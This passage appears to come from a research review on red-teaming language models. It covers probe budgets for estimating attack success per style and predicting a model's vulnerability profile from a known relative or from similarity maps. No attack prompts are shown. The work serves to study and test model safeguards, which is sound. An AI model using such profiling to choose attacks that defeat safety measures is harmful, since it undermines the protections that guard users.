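Measuring a model's weakness to each attack style takes more probes than measuring its average weakness. If a tester spreads 50 probes evenly over ten styles, the average success rate may be accurate to within 7 percentage points, but the estimate for each style rests on only five probes and can easily be off by 20 points. Reaching 7-point accuracy for every style would take 500 probes.

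A map might help with this, judging by one result from Helm and colleagues. They made a separate map for each of 11 categories of harm and found that categories with similar prompts also arranged the models in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.649. How closely two models resemble each other therefore depends partly on the subject. But these maps compare the content of responses, and models whose responses differ in content may still be vulnerable to the same attacks.

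The best evidence that a model's pattern of weaknesses can be predicted comes from models with a known relative. A tester with a library of vulnerability profiles could identify a new fine-tune's pretraining run from a few dozen prompts, then use the profile of another model from that run as the prediction. This prediction would have been almost perfect for the twins that Chang and colleagues tested, but it would probably be less accurate after a company had added its own safety data.

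Angell et al. and Tan et al. also predicted better than chance whether individual attacks would transfer, but their methods' success may come partly from detecting attacks that work on almost any model.

A stricter test would check whether a few probes can predict the interaction term, which is what remains after removing the model's overall vulnerability and the attack's overall strength. None of these prediction studies reports such a test for a model without a known relative.
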